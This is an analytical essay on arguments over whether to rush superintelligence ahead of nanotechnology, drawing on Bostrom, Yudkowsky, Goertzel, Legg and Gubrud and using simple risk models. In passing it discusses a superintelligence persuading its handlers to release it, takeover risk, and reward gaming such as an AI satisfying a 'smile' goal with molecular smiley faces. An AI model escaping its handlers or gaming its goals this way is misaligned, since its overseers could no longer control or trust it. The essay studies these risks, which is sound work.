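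The comparison changes if humanity might never build superintelligence. If *a* is 0.4 and the other figures stay the same, building superintelligence first gives a 60% chance of survival, while developing nanotechnology first and never building superintelligence gives 70%. If there is a probability *p* that somebody builds superintelligence later, the second figure becomes 0.7 × (1 − 0.4*p*), which falls below 60% once *p* exceeds about 36%. Bostrom presumably put *p* well above that. He would also have counted a permanent halt to technology as an existential disaster, so the 70% may overstate the prospects of a world that stops.

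The formula also uses the same *a* in both lines, which treats a superintelligence as equally dangerous whether people build it early or late. Bostrom did not defend this assumption in either paper. If haste makes the AI more dangerous, *a* is larger in the first line and the advantage shrinks or disappears, as it does in Yudkowsky's case for hurrying.

Comparing chances of survival in this way fits a rule of thumb that Bostrom called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, speed is valuable only if it makes a good outcome more likely, and it does not matter in itself whether that outcome comes in 2020 or 2120.

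### What "with great care" requires

Much of the 2003 paper is about what the builders of a superintelligence have to get right. Bostrom thought they might design it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. A well-meaning team might give it the wrong goal, as in his earlier example of the calculating device. Or the superintelligence might create what he called a "false utopia", something that people now think they want but that irreversibly destroys things essential to human flourishing.

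He also thought people might have little chance to correct a mistake. AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, and a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it. If so, people would have to take nearly all their precautions before switching the machine on. That work seems hard to do quickly if they don't yet know what a safe goal looks like.

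He was more confident that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. A friend who cares about you would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, and a machine whose top goal is human welfare would likewise have no reason to replace that goal. He called this point "elementary". The argument applies to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and he thought this was a good reason to give a superintelligence one.

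Bostrom did not say how long a delay safety work would justify, so someone could accept his conclusion and want to finish in five years or spend fifty years on safety first. He also did not estimate how quickly further work makes the superintelligence safer or how quickly the other dangers are growing, and one would need to know both to choose between these schedules.

### The exception for uploading

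Bostrom allowed one main exception, for anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than by writing an AI. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so for them it might be better for nanotechnology to come first. He did not say whether he shared this preference for uploading.

The exception matters only if the risk from AI is fairly high. Let *u* be the risk from a superintelligence that began as an uploaded human. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of survival is (1 − *n*)(1 − *u*). If AI comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk entirely, the chance is 1 − *a*. So even if uploads were perfectly safe, nanotechnology first would be better only if *a* were larger than *n*. With the earlier figures of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of survival is at most 70% with nanotechnology first and 80% with AI first. If *a* were 0.5, nanotechnology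 first would be better as long as *u* stayed below about 29%.

Bostrom had tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as a more likely cause of extinction than badly programmed superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with that ranking has little reason to adopt the exception, which is much more attractive to people who fear AI more than nanotechnology and think that a mind that was once human would be easier to trust.

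### Kurzweil and Goertzel on AI as protection

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that AI could protect people from nanotechnology, but he was more troubled by the danger from AI itself. In a lecture of July 2005, published as Kurzweil (2006), *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, he said that nanotechnology can guard against engineered viruses, and intelligent technology against rogue nanotechnology, because a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. He had no technology to offer against a hostile superintelligence, since people could not build a more intelligent defence.

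Kurzweil answered that he expected AI to emerge from human civilisation, partly inside people's own bodies and brains. He hoped it would take on that civilisation's best values if people practised openness, democracy and the free exchange of information. He admitted that this approach was not foolproof but said it was the best anyone could do. It is a weak safeguard if *a* is large, and it gives little reason to hurry. It might even be a reason to wait if a society needs time to improve its values.

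The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer to Bostrom's position. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) suspected, while acknowledging he could be wrong, that if AI did not come first, whichever technology did would probably lead to it. Nanotechnology would provide extremely powerful computers, and advanced biology would explain the brain in enough detail to copy it in software. If he was right, this supports Bostrom's premise that nobody can avoid the gamble. It also makes developing nanotechnology first look worse, because AI might follow quickly, while people were still dealing with the new weapons.

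Goertzel thought that technology might eventually make it so easy to destroy all life on Earth that somebody would do it. He listed six responses:

- renouncing advanced technology
- changing human culture so that people have less wish to destroy
- building technical and cultural safeguards
- altering the human brain or genome to weaken destructive impulses
- letting AIs that are less destructively irrational than humans take charge of dangerous technologies
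- building AIs that prevent humans from misusing such technologies but do not improve themselves

He thought the last three had the best chances. He preferred building AI to changing brains because many people would refuse to let anyone modify their brains or genes, while a small group could build an AI that affected everyone. This makes AI easier to use as protection, but it also lets a small group impose its mistakes on everyone else.

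The sixth response, an alternative to Bostrom's superintelligence, is Goertzel's imagined "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat smarter than humans whose goal would be to keep itself and human life much as they were. It would analyse surveillance data to find people working on dangerous technologies, and might scan brains around the world for thoughts about building molecular assemblers or self-modifying AIs. Selected humans could continue research very slowly. Goertzel thought a stable machine would be much easier to engineer than one that kept redesigning itself, but he tentatively preferred the self-improving kind, with happiness, growth and choice as its guiding values. He wanted much more research on both.

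A steward might lower *a* and still protect people from nanotechnology, which would make it better than either order in Bostrom's comparison. Its disadvantages are the surveillance and the risk that it would never give up control. If it froze technology permanently, it would cause the "technological arrest" that Bostrom counted as an existential disaster.

Goertzel also doubted that a self-improving AI would keep the goals its builders gave it. He suspected that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" was unlikely to survive the machine's repeated rewriting of itself, though a more abstract principle might. He said that people knew basically nothing about this and would have to learn by experimenting with simpler self-modifying systems. Bostrom's argument about the friend resolves only part of this doubt, because it covers a machine deliberately abandoning its goal but not one that makes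 a mistake while rewriting itself or has no clear top goal. Goertzel's view was only an intuition too, but it was reason enough to doubt that the protector would be as dependable as Bostrom's comparison requires.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel's later paper with Joel Pitt, repeated his advice to develop advanced AI "sooner not later", but for a reason unrelated to nanotechnology. The aim was for ethical theory and working systems to develop together before the technical infrastructure became so good that people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

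### Whether the rescue would arrive in time

A superintelligence can reduce the danger from nanotechnology only if it exists early enough to act. In Kurzweil's worst case, replicators first spread through the biosphere unnoticed, using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. On a signal, they all start copying themselves where they are, and they destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. That would take some fifty doublings of less than two minutes each. If copying that fast is possible, there would be no time to design a defence once the attack began, and a superintelligence that arrived a day later could not help. The defence would have to be in place throughout the biosphere beforehand. As Kurzweil noted, a self-copying immune system spreading around the world would look just like the first stage of such an attack.

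Other dangers may be more gradual but still do their damage before a superintelligence arrives. In *No time for the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder granted for the sake of argument that computers would exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and then quickly become godlike. He thought that would be too late for the climate, because even such machines could not help if people did not solve their problems within a decade. Bostrom had listed environmental destruction among the things a superintelligence with nanotechnology could eliminate, so the two disagree about how much damage it could undo. Schroeder's objection is a good reason not to put off work on a problem because a superintelligence might solve it later, but it does not refute the ordering argument, which is about extinction.

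Superintelligence might also never come to the rescue. Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the Singularity, considered this in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future. But he could imagine that people would never work out how to write the software, and that ever larger projects would fail ever more spectacularly despite better hardware.

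The ordering argument compares two orders as if someone could choose between them, but a donor can only change how likely each one is. Suppose, with the earlier figures of 0.2 for *a* and 0.3 for *n*, that AI has a 25% chance of coming first. The overall chance of survival is then 62%. If the donor's money raises the chance that AI comes first to 35%, survival rises to about 64%. If it instead funds defences that cut the risk of facing nanotechnology without superintelligence from 30% to 20%, survival rises to 68%. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour funding AI. But someone who agrees with Bostrom about the better order can still have good reason to fund defences, especially if AI is unlikely to arrive first.

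### Later versions of the argument

In *Differential Technological Development*, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy discussed Bostrom's policy and pointed out that speeding up AI does not reduce the risk from a technology that would have arrived after AI anyway. If AI is due in 2050 and molecular nanotechnology in 2060, finishing AI in 2045 does not change the risk from nanotechnology.

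It also built a simple model of the value of each year of faster progress, using figures from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave humanity a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points of that coming from AI. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points amount to about 0.16 points a year. If a safe AI removes all other risks, getting it a year earlier avoids that 0.16 points of risk. The gain disappears if hurrying raises the risk from AI by more than about 3.3%, from 5% to roughly 5.16%.

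The result depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If it is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, a 0.12% increase in AI risk cancels the benefit of speeding up progress by a year. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's estimates and assumed that the participants were unusually worried. It concluded that the net effect of faster progress was unclear. This is much more cautious than "as soon as possible", even though its model accepts Bostrom's premise that a safe AI would remove the other dangers.

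Bostrom (2026) returned to the question more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He no longer assumed that the risk from AI is the same whenever it arrives. In his new model, the risk falls as safety work continues, while people go on dying from other causes. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die first. Under many assumptions, he found it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best delay was usually less than ten years, but he warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

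The main danger of waiting has also changed. Bostrom still expected existential risk from other technologies to grow, but most of the urgency now comes from ageing and disease. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. This calculation justifies accepting a very high risk from AI because everyone alive is going to die anyway, whereas the ordering argument could justify it because humanity would have to face the risk from AI at some point.

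This follows only because the 2026 paper measures the interests of people who are already alive. By the standard of Maxipok, longer lives for them would not justify a 97% risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also distinguishes self-interest from the survival of humanity. It finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

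In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the position in Bostrom's new paper "AI accelerationism" and found it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly better than his advice to pause before using it. Häggström, who was 58, was among the people whose lives Bostrom hoped to extend, but he feared that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

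Bostrom had planned for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to also analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, the question he had answered in 2003. When he posted the paper on a discussion forum, he said he had left this analysis out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that he might never get round to it.

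## The objection that a hurried AI is itself an existential risk

Yudkowsky's early plan and Bostrom's ordering argument both treat an AI as equally dangerous whether people build it quickly or slowly. Opponents of haste thought a rushed AI was more likely to kill everyone, so rushing to build one before nanotechnology arrived might only replace one cause of extinction with another. The objection doesn't seem to come from any single text. Members of the Extropians list raised parts of it against Yudkowsky in 1998 and 1999, and he supplied much of the rest after he changed his mind.

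### Brown and den Otter against the early plan

In a message that Brown quoted in late 1998, Yudkowsky said he wanted to build an AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected grey goo a few years after 2000, and thought that trying to slow nanotechnology would only put it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. He also asked whether people really trusted humans more than AIs. He said he might trust himself and two others, but would trust an AI over any of them.

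Brown replied that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He thought people were more likely to come through the Singularity in decent shape if a large community of near-equals brought it about, because they would restrain one another. He also doubted that there was an emergency. He expected nanotechnology to advance in small steps, with no group ever far ahead, because even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle.

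Yudkowsky addressed this kind of proposal years later in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that near-equals can protect one another only if no single member can do catastrophic damage. If any of them could, he wrote, one eventually would, just as dealing cards from a deck eventually turns up the ace of clubs. He also thought that AI would probably make sharp jumps in intelligence, which could leave the first one with no equals, though he said he had no precise calculation to prove it. These are good arguments against relying on Brown's community, but they don't make a single AI trustworthy, and if anything they make it more important to get that AI right.

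In July 1999, den Otter called the plan to create a superintelligence and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity. Den Otter granted that both courses were extremely risky but thought the Singularity had far more destructive potential, and he compared causing one to "using a nuke against a riot (sort of)".

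The comparison to a riot works only if humanity would probably survive nanotechnology. Den Otter thought it might, because nanotechnology left "some room for error". He argued that nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy the world would also let people move into space and live there. They could hide from its weapons or even fight them successfully, but they could do neither against a superhuman AI. He would use AI only if everything else had failed.

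Den Otter preferred to wait for uploading and then upload everyone in the project at once, presumably so that nobody could get a head start and dominate the rest. Yudkowsky called this "a suggestion bordering on the absurd". He was assuming that month that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that the average person could upload by 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators and everyone else on the list from uploading themselves for 20.

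Den Otter took twenty years off the first two figures, reasoning that he only needed a limited number of people to upload and that the Singularity would follow immediately. But he would still have to hold off nanowar for 25 years and AI for 20, which seems far beyond the ability of any private group. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's dates left five years in which nanotechnology could wipe out civilisation before AI arrived. Yudkowsky could reply that this was why he wanted to speed AI up.

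### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in September 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he grew up suspicious of anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either easy applause or enough regulation to kill the technology. In 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to manage, with some talking about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks in which they controlled every bit.

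During that argument he first noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to pursue AI at full speed, so noticing the danger only gave him a different reason.

This makes Yudkowsky's early conviction weak evidence that the danger from nanotechnology justified hurrying, because he had not started with the two dangers and worked out what to do about them. It doesn't refute the plan, since people can find a good argument for something they already wanted to do.

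By 2001 Yudkowsky had noticed the problem of making an AI friendly, but he did not stop. In late 2002 he realised what the AI proposals he had made in 1997 would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the risk he had wanted to tolerate would have killed him. He had never had a program ready to run, but he did not accept that as an excuse, because he had intended to build and run one. He concluded that, given how little he knew, only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

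Before then, he wrote, he had thought of the Singularity as invulnerable. Humanity might die before reaching it, but if humanity survived, the result would be too smart to be corrupted or lost. He had also reasoned that if there are real moral values, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and that if there are none, a world in which it kills everyone is no worse than any other. Someone who believed all this would see almost no point in safety work and no downside to moving faster.

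Yudkowsky therefore dropped the premise that any Singularity is better than none, but kept his preference about the order of technologies. He announced a draft of the 2008 chapter as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, replacing his earlier work. In it, he described whether AI or nanotechnology should come first as "something of a trick question", and thought the answer did not depend much on which was more dangerous. Like Bostrom, he believed success with AI would help with nanotechnology but not the other way round, so all else being equal, he greatly preferred *Friendly* AI to come first.

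Yudkowsky gave more weight than Bostrom to the risk that huge nanocomputers could make AI more dangerous by letting people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

### The argument in steps

The case against haste, put together from these texts, goes roughly like this:

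1. People can work out how to make an AI powerful without working out how to make it safe.
2. Safety work takes time, and a team that hurries has less time for it.
3. An unfriendly superintelligence would destroy everything that the team was hurrying to save.
4. **So:** a team that hurries may win the race and still lose everything, and hurrying makes this more likely.

In June 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky on the SL4 list about the first step. Yudkowsky wanted his chapter to use one of Hibbard's proposals as an example of failure. The proposal, from a 2001 paper, was to hard-wire a superintelligence to recognize happiness in human expressions, voices and body language. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might be satisfied with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called this inconsistent, because the machine would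 be intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human.

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell human smiles from smiley faces, but doubted that it would sort them as its builders wanted. Suppose they train it on three human smiles, labeled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled as bad ones. Later it encounters smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen examples, but so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. The machine can't tell from the new pictures which rule its builders had in mind, and Yudkowsky thought that neither computing power nor "brute intelligence" would solve this.

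Hibbard replied that humans broadly agree about such classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its reinforcement gave it that aim. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine whose aim is to have people agree with it might meet that aim with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

I think Hibbard is right that a superintelligence would probably know what people meant. But his argument works only if the machine also aims to agree with people, and the safety problem is how its builders can give it that aim in a form that it could not satisfy with tiny speakers.

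Hibbard also said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 paper. He wasn't sure the old design would fail, but he thought his newer ideas were more likely to produce a friendly AI. A team that had rushed to finish the old design in 2001 would therefore have built something that Hibbard, though fairly optimistic about safety, opposed building five years later.

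In his chapter, Yudkowsky supports the second step by arguing that nobody can add friendliness to a finished AI at the last minute. Researchers had spent decades improving techniques such as neural networks, whose decisions they could not explain. He feared that the field would accumulate mature, powerful methods that anyone could combine into an unfriendly AI, but that nobody could use to build a friendly one without redoing thirty years of work. If he was right, speeding up AI research in general could make the safety problem harder and leave less time to solve it.

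But a donor could speed up the safety work instead. Paying for more people to work on Friendly AI might bring it forward without making it more dangerous. The second step applies only to attempts to finish sooner by cutting the work short or by speeding up everything except safety.

The third step is what den Otter meant by room for error. Lara Foster, commenting on Yudkowsky's account of his childhood technophilia, thought that a nanotechnology accident would more likely poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, and that governments would then regulate the field heavily. But people might not notice a problem with a self-improving AI until the AI was far more intelligent than they were. Another commenter, Zubon, answered that a machine that copied itself every six minutes would become about a billion machines in three hours. Nobody could pass a regulation that quickly, and perhaps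 only a superintelligence could react in time.

Foster asked why anyone would build a machine that could eat everything around it, and thought that restricting the technology was safer and easier than starting a self-improving AI. Her argument addresses accidents well but is weaker against deliberate attacks, although she suggested regulation to stop "mad-men" from making such weapons. If there is usually some warning before nanotechnology kills everyone, people have a chance to respond that they may not have with AI.

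Some people rejected the first and third steps together. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had never seen a clear argument that an AI without proven friendliness would probably kill everyone, so he constructed one. In his version, such an AI would probably have a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence. The resulting superintelligence would probably not keep humans around, because most possible minds do not share the complex and fragile human value system. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

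Readers of *Less Wrong*, a site devoted to rationality, also discussed whether a selfish AI would have reason to keep people alive. One argued that an AI better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving some work to them, as a rich country gains from trade with a poor one. Others replied that a trader normally can't take its partner apart and use the material to build a more productive one. That reply seems right to me for an AI powerful enough to do this easily, though such an AI might spare people for some other reason.

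Even if most unproven AIs would be safe, hurrying could be a mistake if it added more risk than it removed. The case against haste therefore does not depend on Goertzel's reconstructed conclusion.

### How much extra risk haste can justify

The earlier comparison of the two orders needs only one change to allow for haste. Let *h* be the risk of extinction from a hurried AI, and keep *a* for an unhurried one and *n* for nanotechnology. If the hurried AI arrives first and removes the danger from nanotechnology when it is friendly, humanity survives with probability 1 − *h*. If nobody hurries and nanotechnology comes first, the chance is still (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*). Hurrying pays only if:

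*h* < 1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

The limits for a few values are:

| Risk from nanotechnology (*n*) | Limit on *h* if *a* = 0.2 | Limit on *h* if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.525 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

If *a* is 0.2 and *n* is 0.3, haste can more than double the risk from AI and still be worthwhile. If *n* is only 0.05, haste can add no more than four percentage points to that risk. Open Philanthropy's calculation for a single year of faster progress applies nearly the same condition to a much smaller *n*, which is why it allowed so little extra AI risk.

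Using one existential risk to beat another can therefore sometimes help. A hurried AI with a 40% chance of killing everyone is more dangerous than nanotechnology with a 30% chance, but it can still be the better choice if people would otherwise have to face both nanotechnology and a slower AI. If they could avoid AI altogether, hurrying it would make sense only if its risk were lower than nanotechnology's, and the simple version of the objection would be right.

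Yudkowsky's early estimates made haste look easy to justify. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later and partly joking post, attributes to him a 1999 forecast of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. He gave benevolent superintelligence even odds that year. If *n* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.5, haste is the safer choice as long as *h* is below 0.85. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably conclude that the AI's chance of being hostile hardly mattered.

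By late 2002, he had learned more about what his earlier proposals would do, and he thought they would have killed everyone. On that estimate, *h* was close to 1, and no plausible danger from nanotechnology could justify hurrying.

I think the main difficulty with using the formula to defend haste is that it requires a decent estimate of *h*, and people who hurry are likely to have a poor one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that "if you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance". His rule about safe ground makes more sense as advice to someone who can't estimate the danger than as a conclusion reached by weighing it.

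His later confidence may deserve some suspicion too. A commenter named Cormac noticed that Yudkowsky admitted large mistakes but still wrote as if he had never made one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a much later critique, argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Even if he was badly wrong about *h* in 1999, its true value need not have been near 1.

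The formula also favors haste because, in it, a hurried AI always arrives in time and an unhurried one never does. Suppose instead that an unhurried AI has a 25% chance of coming first and that hurrying raises this to 50%, with *a* still at 0.2 and *n* at 0.3. Humanity's chance of survival without hurrying is then 62%. If it hurries, it has an 85% chance of avoiding a nanotechnology disaster, but it must also survive the hurried AI. The limit on *h* falls from 44% to about 27%, so hurrying improves humanity's chances only if it adds less than about seven percentage points to the AI's risk.

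Accounting for Yudkowsky's point about nanocomputers raises the limit instead. If an AI built after nanotechnology has a 30% chance of killing everyone, rather than 20%, the original limit rises from 44% to 51%.

### Careless projects will not wait for careful ones

The best reply to the objection, which the AI researcher Shane Legg made in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, is that the people who slow down may not be the ones who build the first AI. Legg thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky's group was also small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it was unlikely to finish first. If it didn't, its work would probably not affect humanity's future.

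Legg's policy was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would *probably* kill everyone than one that almost certainly would because its builders had never considered safety.

If a careless rival will win unless a more careful team hurries, the team should compare its own *h* with the risk from the rival's AI. Suppose the rival's AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone and the team's has an 80% chance. Hurrying raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 20%, so Legg's reply does justify speed in this case. The team's 80% risk is far above the 44% limit in the earlier example, but that limit doesn't apply here because it assumed that people could wait for a much safer AI.

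Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that "outcompeting other risks only becomes relevant when you can provide a better outcome". He thought a team should go ahead even with a plan that had a 1% chance of success, if it *knew* those odds and the alternative was a 99.9% chance of doom, since 1% is ten times better than 0.1%. But he saw safety as a very small target, which a slightly wrong design would miss completely. A team that had merely thought about safety might therefore be no better than a rival that hadn't, and would then gain nothing by winning the race.

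The value of Legg's reply therefore depends on whether partial safety work helps a lot. Yvain, a third commenter, thought it did, because an AI that Yudkowsky wrote that day, using his incomplete theory, would already be more likely to be friendly than one written by a competitor who had never considered friendliness. Yvain suggested that Yudkowsky keep researching as long as he was confident he could still beat his competitors. On this view, competition limits how long a team can spend making its AI safer, but doesn't give it a reason to rush from the start.

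Nobody in the exchange knew when that moment would come. A team that overestimates its rivals will stop its safety work too early, and may cause the disaster it feared from them. Carl Shulman agreed that the argument about reckless competitors was "not wrong", but warned that people could apply it in a biased way. Yudkowsky thought the bias came partly from what felt real to AI researchers. They could vividly imagine a headline saying that someone else had got there first, but he suspected that the possibility of killing six billion people by their own mistake did not feel real to them.

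He also wanted researchers to ignore their rivals and the time pressure while they worked, because otherwise they would not see what the problem required. That may be good advice for research, but it doesn't settle when a team should launch. In the 2008 chapter he had written that the first attempt at Friendly AI had to succeed, and that it had to come before some less careful project finished its own AI. He still had a deadline, but the danger he most wanted to beat was now another AI.

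A careful team could also help without finishing first. Nesov suggested convincing the leading project that the danger was real, so that it would let people who understood friendliness work on its AI. A later commenter, Kingreaper, hoped that one group might finish the theory of friendliness as another finished a powerful AI, and that they could combine the two. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult because "do the right thing" was not a module anyone could add. Still, a small group might be more likely to persuade the leader than to overtake it, and it could try without cutting its own safety work short.

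## Arms races between rival developers

Legg's point about careless competitors matters even to a donor who only wants AI to arrive before nanotechnology. Her money may persuade other people to start building AI too, and the race between them may make them all less careful.

### Why self-copying weapons could end the nuclear stalemate

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both drew on *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about states armed with nanotechnology. Gubrud thought that the nuclear stalemate held partly because neither superpower could gain much by getting ahead. Once each could destroy the other, more warheads made little difference, and the other side could match them anyway. The two countries had no reason to build warheads faster, though they could probably have built them several times as fast without intolerable strain.

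This stalemate took years to stabilize. Throughout the 1950s, American forces stayed ready to launch a massive first strike if a major war looked inevitable, even after the Soviet Union could clearly retaliate. The Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet bomb, as both sides were moving to missiles that left only minutes of warning. Gubrud likewise expected nanotechnology to be most dangerous while it was new and nobody could be sure what a rival could do.

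Gubrud thought a stalemate would be much harder to reach with self-copying machines. If an assembler can copy itself in fifteen minutes, a state that starts an hour after its rival is four doublings behind and has one weapon for every sixteen of its rival's. He thought that a mature system might turn all the available raw material into weapons in about a day. Early systems would be slower, but a state still could not safely wait once a hostile rival had begun. He also doubted that any state would long keep its forces at a tiny fraction of what it could cheaply build, even without an open quarrel.

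The pressure to strike first comes from the weapons' locations. In the cold war, each side could hide missile submarines in the ocean, so neither could hope to destroy all of the other's missiles at once. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make anything as large as a submarine impossible to hide. Opposing machines would fill the same seas and orbits, and as their numbers grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy and could destroy it sooner. An attacker who struck everywhere at once would do much of the damage before any warning could arrive, even at the speed of light.

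Nuclear weapons might not keep the peace between such states. Gubrud described assembler-built machinery that could dig deep shelters for a whole population within days, masses of cheap interceptors, and insect-sized devices that could sabotage an enemy's missiles. But he also pointed out that a threatened state could respond by building far more warheads, possibly millions with nanotechnology. He thought these ought to deter an attack, though he wasn't sure commanders would stay calm enough for deterrence to work. He gave good reasons to expect an unstable confrontation but did not rule out a frightening new stalemate, so his conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete" is stronger than his argument supports.

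Gubrud also dismissed the hope of escaping into space as "unrealistic fantasy". He argued that anyone who tried to seize territory there would provoke a war, and the other side might attack the settlers first. Yudkowsky praised Gubrud's paper a year before he published his plan, but he still made survival stations in space his first priority if nanotechnology arrived before AI.

Gubrud's argument favors assemblers arriving before AI, while Bostrom's favors the reverse. An AI able to replace people in factories, laboratories and armies could run a fully automated war industry, which is also a self-copying system, though a slower one. Gubrud thought that perhaps the worst case for an arms race would be assemblers arriving at the same time as AI, or after others had worked out its design, because states could then turn the first assembler into an arsenal very quickly. If assemblers came early,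 people would have a better chance to get used to them.

Gubrud and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who would control AI. Gubrud imagines AIs that design and operate weapons for rival governments, while Bostrom imagines a superintelligence powerful enough to stop governments from using such weapons. Getting AI first therefore helps only if that AI quickly becomes more powerful than any state, or makes the state that controls it more powerful than the others. If several states get comparable AIs at about the same time, they may fight the war that AI was supposed to prevent.

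### Who should get nanotechnology first

According to the science writer Ed Regis, whom Anissimov quotes in *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Drexler reasoned that if somebody was going to develop nanotechnology with or without his help, it was crucial that America or another free democracy do so first. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had argued that a state with assemblers could build a decisive military force very quickly, and that the democracies should use a lead to prepare defences. On this view, a responsible country that holds back gives its lead to a less responsible one.

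Gubrud doubted that any country would get a large enough lead. Even the United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind. The leader would have at most a few years either to impose a world order that prevented rivals from arming or to prepare for a confrontation with them. He doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy would start an unprovoked war even against a rival that had lost its nuclear weapons. Drexler could reply that a country can build defences without attacking anyone, but by Gubrud's account even shelters would alarm a rival, because a country whose people can survive retaliation is less deterred from striking.

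Drexler knew that one developer's lead could prompt others to try to catch up. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of his later book with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, imagines a somewhat isolated Japan building the first molecular manipulator. The Japanese announce impressive results but keep their methods secret. The secrecy hardly delays anyone, because the announcement persuades even short-sighted funding agencies elsewhere to support similar projects. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and an American project with military funding follows a year later. None of these countries is particularly hostile, and all have been allies for years. But military planners have to consider what the others could do, and the story ends in an arms race among several powers, each quietly preparing to strike first.

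The story illustrates how an arms race can start without an aggressor or a leaked design, though a story can't establish that this would happen. Other countries learn from the announcement that an assembler is possible, which may be the main thing they needed to know.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a volunteer group that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in December 2002, wanted to develop nanotechnology quickly without letting one country own it. The founders said in an interview, *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006), that it should arrive "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". They considered it risky but thought the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development. By "responsible", they meant first guarding against an arms race, then preventing a monopoly by one nation, bloc or company. A medium-sized nation with sole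 control of the technology would be a superpower, and if ruthless enough, would probably become the only one.

CRN therefore disagreed with Drexler about who should be first. The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* summarises a CRN report that favoured an "early, closely guarded, international development program". CRN thought that small nanofactories (its term for desktop factories that build with atomic precision) would be very easy to smuggle, and that overly strict rules would create a dangerous black market for them. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed widespread use of a relatively large, self-contained nanofactory under central control, which they thought would pose no inherent danger. Gubrud's point about cost may be another reason to start an international programme early, while few others can afford to compete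 with it.

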